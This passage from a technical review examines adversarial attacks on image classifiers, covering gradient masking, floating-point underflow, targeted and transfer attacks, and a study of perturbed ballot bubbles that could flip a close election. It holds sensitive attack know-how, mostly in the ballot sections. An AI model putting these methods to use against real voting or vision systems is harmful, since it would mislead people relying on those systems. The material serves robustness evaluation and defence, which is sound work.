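Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure of one-step adversarial training, reverses the effect of budget more directly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracked a network through this failure and found that perturbations a fifth as long as FGSM's became more effective than full-length ones. The paper suggests that training had created a new boundary around the full-length perturbations. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows the same distortion in a plot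 of the decision boundary.

### Errors that the search finds and loses

An iterative attack can find an input that the network misclassifies and still report failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that many implementations return the last point of the search, even when only an earlier point fooled the network. This affected the PGD code in four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Saving every success as it occurs fixes the problem.

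Separate runs at different budgets can also take different paths and end at different points. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of small quantum-computing classifiers, the loss that PGD reached rose steadily with the budget in 35 of 40 distinct sets of runs, and dipped somewhere in the other five. The study carried every candidate from a smaller budget over to the larger ones, where it is still allowed, so the resulting curve can't fall. This is legitimate because each point on the curve still corresponds to a real perturbation, but it hides the dips, which are a useful warning, so the study kept the separate runs as well.

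Carrying candidates over doesn't help if the attack found nothing at the smaller budgets either.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a network look more robust than it is, because following the gradient doesn't lead the attack to the errors that are there. For example, Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy loss on a published CIFAR-10 defence, at an epsilon of 0.031. Nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so the attack achieved almost nothing. When they divided the network's logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

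Gradients can also point an attack in unhelpful directions without being zero. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a label and receives a reward if it is right. On CIFAR-10, one small network kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% after ordinary training. Its gradients were smaller and changed direction erratically from step to step. But adversarial images made on an ordinarily trained network still fooled it, so the errors were still there and had only become harder to find. Zou and colleagues present the disruption as a useful layer of defence on top of adversarial training. For a network trained by reinforcement learning alone, the transfer result is a good reason not to treat 56% as its robust accuracy.

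A low success rate can have causes other than masking. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (*Keep It Real*, 2025) attacked ImageNet classifiers that compress and reconstruct each image before labelling it. To get around possible masking, one of their attacks computed gradients through a second network trained to imitate the compressor. At an epsilon of 8/255, a ResNet-50 classifier with one such compressor kept 8.6% accuracy when the reconstructions were less realistic and 21.2% when they were more realistic. They conclude that realism itself makes attacks harder. That may be right, but their attacks normally ran for only ten steps, so stronger ones might narrow the gap.

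### Masking in ballot scanners

The clearest example of a larger budget yielding fewer errors comes from undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a US ballot. The images are greyscale, 40 by 50 pixels, and labelled either mark or non-mark. The training data included "swatches", artificial images close to the border between the two labels.

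They attacked 500 marks and 500 non-marks that each classifier had labelled correctly. The attack was Auto-PGD, once with cross-entropy loss and once with the difference between the two logits as the loss. These are the robust accuracies of the three convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters:

| Network and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
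| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, logit difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN, logit difference | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

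When the attack uses cross-entropy, ResNet-20 seems to become almost four times as robust as the budget rises from 4/255 to 16/255. With the other loss, the attack succeeds on every image at every budget. The network and the allowed changes are the same in both rows, so the apparent robustness comes entirely from the choice of loss.

### How the gradient becomes zero

Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to 32-bit arithmetic by comparing two similar-looking swatches, A and B, both labelled as marks. ResNet-20 gave A a zero gradient and B a non-zero one. Their logits were:

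| Swatch | Mark | Non-mark | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.218 | −48.582 | 97.800 |
| B | 18.516 | −18.059 | 36.575 |

Softmax turns A's logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing each by their sum:

e^49.218 ≈ 2.37 × 10²¹

e^−48.582 ≈ 7.96 × 10⁻²²

The second number is so much smaller than the first that adding it doesn't change the stored sum. The computer therefore stores the probability of "mark" as exactly 1. The probability of "non-mark" should be 7.96 × 10⁻²² divided by 2.37 × 10²¹, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer stores it as 0.

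The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities minus the correct answer, which for a mark is (1, 0):

(1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0)

Backpropagation multiplies this result by the weights of each earlier layer, so the gradient is zero at every pixel. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the image doesn't change.

For B, the probability of "non-mark" is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The computer can still store a number this small, and a sign-based attack uses only its sign.

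With two classes, the wrong class's probability is roughly e^−m, where m is the margin. It drops below the smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, once the margin exceeds 87.3. The format also includes less precise numbers, called subnormals, down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so it can represent A's 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. That value becomes exactly zero only if the hardware or software rounds subnormals to zero, which Mahmood and colleagues do not discuss. Above a margin of about 104, the probability rounds to zero either way.

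The counts of zero gradients closely match the accuracy figures. SimpleCNN had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD on 498 of 500 marks and on none of the 500 non-marks. If an attack fools every non-mark and fails on 498 marks, robust accuracy is 498 out of 1,000, or 49.8%. This is the cross-entropy figure at 32/255 and 64/255.

Zero gradients explain why the attack fails on ResNet-20, but not why it fails more often at larger budgets. That may happen because Auto-PGD's first step is proportional to epsilon, so a larger first step can move the image directly into a region where the network is extremely confident and the gradient is zero. Under ordinary PGD, the same network's accuracy was 16.6% at every budget, which suggests that the way Auto-PGD searches contributes to the increase in failures.

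The logit difference avoids the problem because it skips softmax. For a mark, the gradient of this difference with respect to the two logits is (−1, 1), however confident the network is. Mahmood and colleagues adapted it from the DLR loss, keeping only the numerator because the denominator needs a third class. This gives up DLR's protection against rescaled logits, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle mask gradients again. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) instead keeps cross-entropy and rescales the logits by a factor chosen to minimize rounding errors, and reports stronger attacks than with DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

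### Printed ballots

An attacker who tampers with ballots has to get the perturbation through a printer and a scanner. Mahmood and colleagues imagined a compromised printing company that supplies ballots with bubbles that look empty but register as marks. They printed 500 attacked empty bubbles per classifier on an office laser printer, scanned them and cleaned up the scans with a separate network. Besides the convolutional networks, they tested a linear classifier (SVM) and two vision transformers (CaiT and Twins), a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to each other. The share of bubbles still read as empty was:

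| Classifier | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 84.8% | 98.4% | 22.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT | 100% | 100% | 97.4% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins | 100% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 99.4% | 100% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 80.4% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.2% |
| SimpleCNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

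Before printing, the attack fooled all six classifiers on every bubble at 16/255. Printing and scanning removed most of that effect for four of them. ResNet-20's accuracy also rises between 16/255 and 32/255, even though these attacks used the logit difference. The mismatch here comes from optimizing the digital image for the classifier alone. A larger perturbation that works better before printing won't necessarily survive the printer, scanner and clean-up better.

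Mahmood and colleagues judged perturbations of up to 8/255 imperceptible on screen and up to 16/255 imperceptible on paper. They based this on looking at the images themselves and did not test voters. If they are right about paper, an invisible attack succeeds on every bubble for the SVM, 86% for CaiT, 16% for Twins and 4% for ResNet-20. The SVM result matters less than it seems because that classifier misread 15% of the printed bubbles without any attack. CaiT is more worrying because it made no errors on unattacked bubbles.

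### How a 10% success rate could flip a race

Robust accuracy of 90% would be excellent on most benchmarks, but it may not be enough in a close election. Mahmood and colleagues consider a two-candidate race in which the attacker's candidate trails by two points and 12% of voters leave the race blank, as in Nevada's 2020 state legislative races. Every ballot carries an attacked bubble for the trailing candidate, and the scanner misreads 10% of these bubbles as marked.

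On a ballot with no choice in that race, a misread bubble becomes a vote for the trailing candidate. On a ballot for the leader it creates an overvote, and the machine returns the ballot to the voter. They assume that 30% of these voters submit it again anyway, so that it counts for neither candidate, while the rest fill in a new ballot successfully. Starting from 39.5% and 41.5%, the totals become:

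Trailing candidate: 39.5% + 12% × 0.10 = 40.7%

Leading candidate: 41.5% × (1 − 0.10 × 0.30) ≈ 40.3%

The starting figures contain an error, because 39.5%, 41.5% and 12% add up to only 93%. Starting from 43% and 45% instead gives 44.2% and 43.65%, so the attacker's candidate still wins by about half a point.

The calculation depends heavily on the blank votes. If nobody left the race blank, the leader would lose about 1.5 points under the same attack and the other candidate would gain nothing, which isn't enough to close a two-point gap. The calculation also assumes that the attacker controls every ballot and that no audit of the paper ballots catches the change. Three of Nevada's 52 state legislative races in 2020 had margins below 2%. Mahmood and colleagues did not test any classifier from a real voting machine.

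### Checking an attack with an unlimited budget

Carlini and colleagues recommend raising the budget until the attack always succeeds, a check that would have exposed the ballot problem immediately. At an l-infinity budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace an image with any other image, so ResNet-20's 64.4% accuracy at that budget can't be real.

The check catches failures that a search for reversals would miss. PGD's 16.6% on ResNet-20 stays constant as epsilon grows and never reaches zero. On a version of ResNet-20 trained without the swatches, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 100% at every budget up to 255/255. Plateaus can also appear at more ordinary budgets. In tests on a CIFAR-100 defence, *SDM* reports that Carlini and Wagner's attack stalled at 89.03% success at l2 budgets of 2.5 and 3.0, where Auto-PGD reached 99.71% and 99.96%. At a budget of 0.5, Carlini and Wagner's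 attack was slightly ahead of Auto-PGD.

An attack can pass the check, with robust accuracy that never rises as the budget grows and eventually reaches zero, and still be too weak at the budgets that matter. On Twins, Mahmood and colleagues measured 24.3% robust accuracy at 4/255 with cross-entropy, and 0% at every larger budget. When the attack used the logit difference instead, accuracy at 4/255 was 1.1%. With no limit on the change, even a crude search can find an error somewhere, so reaching zero doesn't show that an attack finds the errors close to the image.

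Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and expect that some useless defences would pass all of it. They also advise checking that iterative attacks beat single-step ones and that attacks with gradients beat those without. The ballot networks fail the first check. On the ResNet-20 trained without swatches, single-step FGSM reduced accuracy to 50% at 64/255, while the iterative attacks PGD and Auto-PGD left it at 100%.

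*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a stricter test at the budget of interest. It modifies the classifier so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget, then counts how often the attack finds one. For one published defence, the original attack succeeded on only 4% of images. Correcting how the attack handled some of the network's layers and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised this to 100%. An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images, though better attacks later beat a few evaluations that had passed.

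## Forcing a chosen wrong label

A targeted attacker needs one particular wrong label, and some labels take a larger change than others. For a given input x, each wrong class k has its own threshold, the size of the smallest change that makes the network answer k:

ε_k(x) = min ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) = k

The input's minimal perturbation, which decides whether an untargeted attack can succeed, is the smallest of these thresholds.

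In the toy classifier, B's threshold is 0.05. Class C's logit starts 2.0 below A's. The change (−t, t, t, −t) raises C's logit by 20t, more than any other change of that size, so C's logit equals A's at t = 0.10. By then B's logit has fallen to 0.9, too low for B to be the predicted label. C starts four times as far behind A as B does, but its threshold is only twice B's, because the absolute values of C's weights add up to 20 and those of B's weights add up to 10.

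With many wrong classes, a single figure for targeted difficulty depends on which target the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner report three: the easiest target for each image, a target picked at random, and the hardest target for each image. The figure for the easiest target is the untargeted threshold. For the toy input, the three cases look like this:

| Budget | Labels within reach | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
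|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | none | fails | 0% success | fails |
| 0.07 | B | succeeds | 50% success | fails |
| 0.12 | B and C | succeeds | 100% success | succeeds |

Some thresholds can be infinite. Suppose the toy classifier had a fourth class, D, with a logit of 0.5 and weights half as large as B's. Any change that raises D's logit by u would then raise B's by 2u. D needs a u of at least 1.5 to match A's logit of 2.0, but by then B's logit is at least 4.5, so no budget makes the classifier output D. Real networks could in principle have such classes too, but the attacks in the experiments below reached nearly every target they tried.

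### Losses that aim at a target

To aim at a class y*, the attacker lowers the loss for y* instead of raising the loss for the correct label. Targeted FGSM is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y*))

and targeted PGD repeats the step with a smaller size α, projecting back into the budget each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y*)) )

On the toy input, targeted FGSM moves along (1, −1, 1, −1) when aimed at B and along (−1, 1, 1, −1) when aimed at C. Each is the best l-infinity direction for its target. Untargeted FGSM moves in the same direction as the attack aimed at B, so it produces B at every ε above 0.05. It doesn't produce C at any ε, because C's logit stays at 0 along that direction.

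An untargeted attack whose loss depends only on the correct class lowers that class's probability without specifying which wrong class should gain. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), a study of attacks that use few queries, calls this "class drift". Some untargeted attacks instead use the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong class. This gives them a specific wrong class to push toward at each step, but that class can change during the run, and the attacker doesn't choose it.

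The targeted loss of Carlini and Wagner works on logits:

f(x′) = max( largest other logit − z_y*, −κ )

With κ = 0, this is the same f as in their minimum-norm attack, which stops at a tie. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, so a more confident wrong answer requires a larger change. In the toy classifier, a κ of 1 means C has to reach 3.0 instead of 2.0, which takes an l-infinity change of 0.15 instead of 0.10.

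Carlini and Wagner add this loss to a penalty on the size of the change. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, drop the penalty and minimize the loss alone within a fixed ε. They adapt Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution and write each pixel value as

½(b − a) · tanh(w) + ½(b + a), with a = max(x − ε, 0) and b = min(x + ε, 1)

and search over w, which keeps the value within both the budget and the valid range. The attack no longer has to search for the penalty weight c, and on CIFAR-10 it took 0.07 seconds per image, compared with 1.18 for Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack.

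### Epsilon as a limit and as a dial

To force a particular error, an attacker usually picks a target label, computes a perturbation direction for it and uses epsilon to limit the perturbation's size. Epsilon determines which labels are within reach, and the direction determines which of them the network gives. In the toy classifier, an attacker can force only B when epsilon is between 0.05 and 0.10, but can force either B or C at any epsilon above 0.10.

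Alternatively, the attacker fixes a direction and uses epsilon as a dial, so that the distance alone selects the label. Take the toy input and move it by s along (0.5, 0, 1, −1). B's logit rises by 4s and C's by 7.5s:

| Distance s | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | A |
| 0.125 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.94 | A and B tie |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.25 | B |
| 0.43 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | B and C tie |
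| 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 | C |

The predicted label is therefore A up to an epsilon of 0.125, B up to about 0.43, and C after that. Changing epsilon does let the attacker choose the wrong label here, but it requires large perturbations. B takes two and a half times its threshold, and C takes more than four times its own. Above about 0.43, the attack no longer produces B, although a different perturbation of the same size still could.

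The label that a given distance produces also depends on the input. Suppose a second input has logits of 2.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.0 for C, with the same weights. Along the same direction, C overtakes A at a distance of 0.133, and B never comes first. A distance of 0.3 therefore gives B on the first input but C on the second.

Carlini and Wagner tested something close to this on real networks. They computed the targeted FGSM direction once for each image and target, then searched for any epsilon that produced the target. This is a generous test of whether changing epsilon alone can produce a chosen label, since each direction was already aimed at that label. They also ran an iterative version.

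| Dataset | Random target, one direction | Random target, iterative | Hardest target, one direction | Hardest target, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 99% | 0% | 98% |

With 1,000 classes, in 98% of cases no value of epsilon along the one-step attack's line produced the target label. The iterative attack nearly always reached the target, so inputs that the networks would give that label did exist nearby. The one-step attack failed because its direction wasn't good enough, and changing epsilon doesn't change the direction.

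An untargeted attack may still produce the same few labels repeatedly. *Almost for Free* (2026) attacks ImageNet networks by passing every image through one small filter designed to cause any error. When the filter could change images by only about 8 brightness levels (root mean squared), 39.1% of the successful attacks on a ResNet produced the label "window screen". At about 25 levels, "window screen" was rare and the most common label was "swing", at 20.1%. If errors were spread evenly, each class would get about 0.1%. The strength of the attack clearly affected the label, but the attacker chose neither one. The filter was also optimized separately for each strength, so the direction of the change varied along with its size.

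In *Multi-attacks* (2023), Fort optimized a single perturbation P for a picture of an airplane so that an ImageNet network would give five chosen labels at five strengths: class 111 for P, 222 for 2P, and so on up to 555 for 5P. Each label also held at nearby strengths. A random direction would almost never do this. In Fort's simple model, where each strength lands on one of 1,000 classes at random, the chance of getting all five labels is 1 in 10¹⁵. The attacker therefore controls the labels by optimizing the direction, and changing the strength only selects among them.

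Fort also made a perturbation that produces the same wrong label over a wide range of strengths. With it, the network classified a picture of a bird as "nematode" at every multiple from P to 60P and continued to do so up to about 160P, although the optimization stopped at 60P. Both demonstrations used single images and required full access to the network. The airplane picture has only 32 by 32 pixels, and Fort describes the perturbation as large, so this isn't a way to choose labels within an ordinary perturbation budget.

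### Turning cats into dogs

In *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, Dou, Osher and Wang (2018) used ten iterations of targeted FGSM to try to make a ResNet-56 network classify CIFAR-10 pictures of cats as dogs. The success rate rose until epsilon was about 0.015, then fell as epsilon increased further.

Their epsilon, however, is the size of each step, and they capped the total change at 0.1, or 25.5 brightness levels, throughout. Ten steps of 0.01 can already reach that cap, so larger steps did not allow a larger total change. The success rate most likely fell after its peak because the steps had become too coarse to land in the "dog" region and stay there. At a fixed step size of 0.02, adding iterations kept raising the success rate.

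Their theory suggests why targeted steps are especially prone to overshooting. For a linear classifier followed by softmax, they prove that an untargeted FGSM step of any size never lowers the loss for the correct label. Their proof that a targeted step never raises the target's loss holds only for ε below a certain bound. The difference arises because the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a step that starts uphill keeps going up, while one that starts downhill can pass the bottom and climb the other side.

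The toy classifier has such a bottom along the direction (0.5, 0, 1, −1). B's probability rises from 35% to a peak of about 47% near a distance of 0.28. It gets no higher because A and C are both still close to B. As C becomes more likely, B's probability falls, reaching 12% at a distance of 1. An attacker who wanted B but stepped that far would get C instead.

Dou and colleagues' proof for neural networks requires ε to be small enough that no unit switches on or off during the step, so that the network behaves linearly. Even then, they prove only that the target class's loss doesn't rise. The target's probability can rise from 1% to 5% without the target becoming the network's answer. They therefore claim more than they prove when they say in their summary that targeted FGSM can push any image into any class within a specific regime.

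### What a chosen label costs

Iterative attacks can measure the thresholds themselves. These are the average distances that Carlini and Wagner found in 2016 with their own attacks, which reached every target they tried:

| Dataset and norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Random ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
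| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, l2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The gap on ImageNet was far larger in l0, where the attack changed 48 pixels for the easiest target label, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest.

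The CIFAR-10 ratios are probably a little too high, because the network was only 80% accurate and the easiest distance is zero for an image it already misclassifies. If these zeros make up a fifth of the images, the average easiest distance for the rest is about 0.21 in l2, and a random target takes a perturbation about 1.6 times as large as the easiest one. For ImageNet, where the network classified every image correctly to begin with, Carlini and Wagner approximated the easiest and hardest targets by trying 100 random classes. The true gap between the easiest and hardest of all 999 wrong classes is likely wider.

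On undefended networks like these, the usual budgets hardly restrict the attacker's choice. The hardest CIFAR-10 target needed a perturbation of 0.019 on average, or 4.8 brightness levels, well within 8/255. Liu and colleagues found the same with their fixed-budget attack. They tried all nine wrong labels for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and reached 100% success at 7 levels. On MNIST they needed 50 levels (about 0.20), less than the standard 0.3. On ImageNet, with ten random targets per image, 2 levels were enough, and a single level gave over 70% success.

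Carlini and Wagner write that changing the lowest bit of each pixel value, which is one level, can make a network give an ImageNet picture any desired label. Their averages don't quite support this, since their untargeted attack needed about one level, while forcing a random target label took 1.5 and forcing the hardest took 2.6.

Much more recent measurements include networks trained to resist attacks. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) used three image collections: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures labeled by which of ten generators made them. At each of four image resolutions, they took the most robust of 16 networks and searched for the smallest l2 change to each image. They recorded the mean squared error (MSE) at which 90% of attacks succeeded, separately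 for untargeted and targeted attacks.

Since MSE is based on the squared l2 length, the square root of each MSE ratio shows how many times longer a targeted change has to be:

| Images | Average target, MSE ratio | Average target, l2 ratio | Hardest target, MSE ratio | Hardest target, l2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 2.17–3.82 | 1.5–2.0 | 2.97–6.25 | 1.7–2.5 |
| Food | 2.63–3.56 | 1.6–1.9 | 4.15–5.46 | 2.0–2.3 |
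| AI-generated pictures | 2.27–3.90 | 1.5–2.0 | 3.41–6.48 | 1.8–2.5 |

Across the four resolutions, a targeted attacker needed a change 1.5 to 2 times as large as an untargeted attacker did, or up to about 2.5 times as large for the hardest target. For food pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, the untargeted change had a root mean squared size of 2.4 brightness levels, compared with 4.1 for the average target and 4.8 for the hardest.

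"Hardest" has a weaker meaning here than in Carlini and Wagner's table. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues look for the one class that is hardest to reach across the whole collection, whereas Carlini and Wagner look for the hardest class for each image, which requires a perturbation at least as large. The number of classes probably matters too. With 1,000 classes, the nearest wrong class is likely to be closer and the farthest one farther away, which may be part of the reason Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet ratios are higher. Applying a factor of 2 to a large classifier would be risky, because that factor comes from collections with 30 classes or fewer.

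The comparison may also slightly overstate how much larger a change must be to force a chosen label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size of their untargeted attack to get the smallest changes, but kept it fixed for the targeted one. Better tuning could have made the targeted changes smaller and lowered the ratios.

### Which targets are easy

A target class is easy to reach if its logit starts close behind the top class's or if small changes to the image raise it quickly. The wrong class with the highest logit on the clean image is often the easiest target, and most untargeted errors fall in that class. An attacker choosing a target without looking at the logits can use similarity in meaning to the true class as a rough guide.

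Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, measured how the target class's similarity to the true class affects an attack's success. For each ImageNet class, they found the most and least similar other classes according to four sources: WordNet (a database of word meanings) and the models BERT, TinyLlama and CLIP. They then ran five attacks on three networks. Depending on the source, the attacks reached their target on average 46% to 56% of the time when aimed at the most similar class, and 39% to 44% of the time when aimed at the least similar.

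The difference is real but modest, and the averages include weak attacks such as FGSM. The attacks changed the label roughly 80% of the time in both cases, so a large share of the failed targeted attacks still produced a wrong label, just not the one the attacker wanted. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 12 models that take both images and text, using attacks computed on other models. It also found slightly more similar pairs among the successful attacks, but it doesn't treat this as evidence that similarity caused the success.

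Carlini and Wagner singled out turning a 7 into a 6 as the worst case among handwritten digits. It was one of the few pairs for which their l2 attack left visible marks. Their grid had only one example of each digit, so the result might differ for another 7.

An earlier study of digits, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), found that hard pairs needed a larger change than easy pairs to leave the original class. Once the image had left it, the remaining change needed to reach the target was about the same for both. The toy classifier behaves similarly. On the direct route to C, the label stays A until 0.10 and then becomes C without passing through B, so all the extra change needed to reach C instead of B occurs while the label is still correct.

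Aiming at one class can also help or hinder another. Dou and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier under the l2 norm. If w stands for a class's list of weights, a small push from the correct class y towards a target t makes a third class k gain on y exactly when

(w_k − w_y) · (w_t − w_y) > 0

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the toy classifier A's weights are all zero, so the test for B and C is −20 − 20 + 5 + 5 = −30. A push towards either class lowers the other. For two similar classes, such as two breeds of cat, the result would more often be positive, so an attack aimed at one breed may raise the other as well and end on the wrong one.

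Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared every source class with every target class and found no pair that was safe from targeted attack in practice.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A defence can look much stronger when tested only against targeted attacks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version. On ImageNet, at an l-infinity budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy against white-box attacks, compared with 3.9% for their version of ordinary adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

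All the attacks behind these figures targeted either a random class or the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Kannan and colleagues also used only targeted attacks in training, because ImageNet contains many nearly identical classes, such as similar dog breeds, and an untargeted attack that swaps one breed for another isn't very meaningful.

It is fair to object to counting every error equally, but testing random targets understates how vulnerable the network is. Suppose that for every image, 10 of the 999 wrong classes can be reached within the budget. An untargeted attack can then succeed on every image, while an attack on a random target can succeed only about 1% of the time. The 10 reachable classes need not all be near-synonyms of the right one. Training on random targets also seldom tests the network where it is weakest, because a random target is the nearest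 wrong class only about once in a thousand tries.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) point out in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that targeted attacks are stronger than untargeted ones, but a defence that withstands only targeted attacks is weaker than one that withstands untargeted attacks.

They then attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released, with these results at 16/255:

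| Attack | Attacker's success | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random target | 98.6% | 0.6% |
| Untargeted | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The defence also failed against random targets, so it isn't an example of a network that resists targeted attacks but not untargeted ones. The original test had established little, because Kannan and colleagues used at most 10 steps of 2/255, too few to cross the whole budget. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, though raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the released evaluation code had already lowered accuracy considerably. They found that the defence had made the loss surface bumpier around some images, which slowed the attack without removing the errors.

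Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. Nobody outside the team could therefore check the 27.9% directly. Even if the figure was right, the published test did not measure how those models performed against an untargeted attack.

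## Forcing a chosen answer from a model the attacker cannot inspect

Carlini and Wagner could force almost any label because they had the network's gradients. A company that sells access to a model online usually keeps the parameters secret, so outsiders see only the model's answers. An attacker can instead compute the altered input on a surrogate, a model whose parameters are available, and submit it to the target model, called the victim. If the input also fools the victim, the attack has transferred.

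### Why a chosen answer transfers poorly

Suppose the toy classifier is the surrogate. The victim has the same three classes and the same logits at the input, but its weights are (−1, 1, 4, −4) for B and (−5, 5, 4, −1) for C. An attacker who wants C moves the features by t along (−1, 1, 1, −1), the best direction on the surrogate, where it raises C's logit by 20t and lowers B's by 6t. On the victim, the same move raises C's logit by 15t but also raises B's by 10t.

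| Budget t | Surrogate's label | Victim's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | A | A |
| 0.12 | C | B |
| 0.32 | C | C |

The victim misclassifies the input at any budget above 0.05, but it outputs B instead of the attacker's chosen label, C, until the budget reaches 0.30. An attacker who could inspect the victim would need only 0.15 to force C, so working from the surrogate doubles the budget needed.

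Real networks show the same asymmetry. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how often adversarial versions of each starting image transfer. No image had a transfer rate above 0.6 for targeted attacks, and very few reached 0.8 even for untargeted ones. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, suggests that transfer gets harder as the target gets more specific. An attacker who wants a particular five-word transcription is choosing from about 10²⁶ possibilities, compared with 10 labels in CIFAR-10.

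Transfer studies commonly use an l-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the ImageNet benchmark's 4/255. Liu and colleagues needed only 2/255 to force random ImageNet labels on networks they could inspect. The larger budget helps make up for a perturbation direction that only partly suits the victim model, but it also makes the change easier to see. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants judged about 32% of the images from one attack at 16/255 to be altered.

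### More steps, more surrogates or a larger budget

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) found that many earlier attacks had stopped too soon to achieve targeted transfer, which researchers had long thought extremely difficult. They typically ran for 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted transfer but not for targeted. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps with an epsilon of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, and randomly resized the image during the search so that the result would depend less on one surrogate.

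They also replaced the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident in the target, with the negative of the target's logit, whose gradient with respect to that logit is always −1. They credit this constant gradient for the attack's continued improvement. That is probably not the full explanation, because their steps use only the gradient's sign, which doesn't depend on its scale. Cross-entropy also lowers the logits of other classes to which the surrogate assigns high probability, which may tie the perturbation more closely to that surrogate.

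These are the targeted success rates with the new loss:

| Surrogate and victim | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| Inception v3 to ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

With cross-entropy, the first pair reached only 42.6% after 300 steps. The choice of surrogate and victim matters more than the number of steps, since 300 steps from Inception v3 achieve less than 20 steps from ResNet-50.

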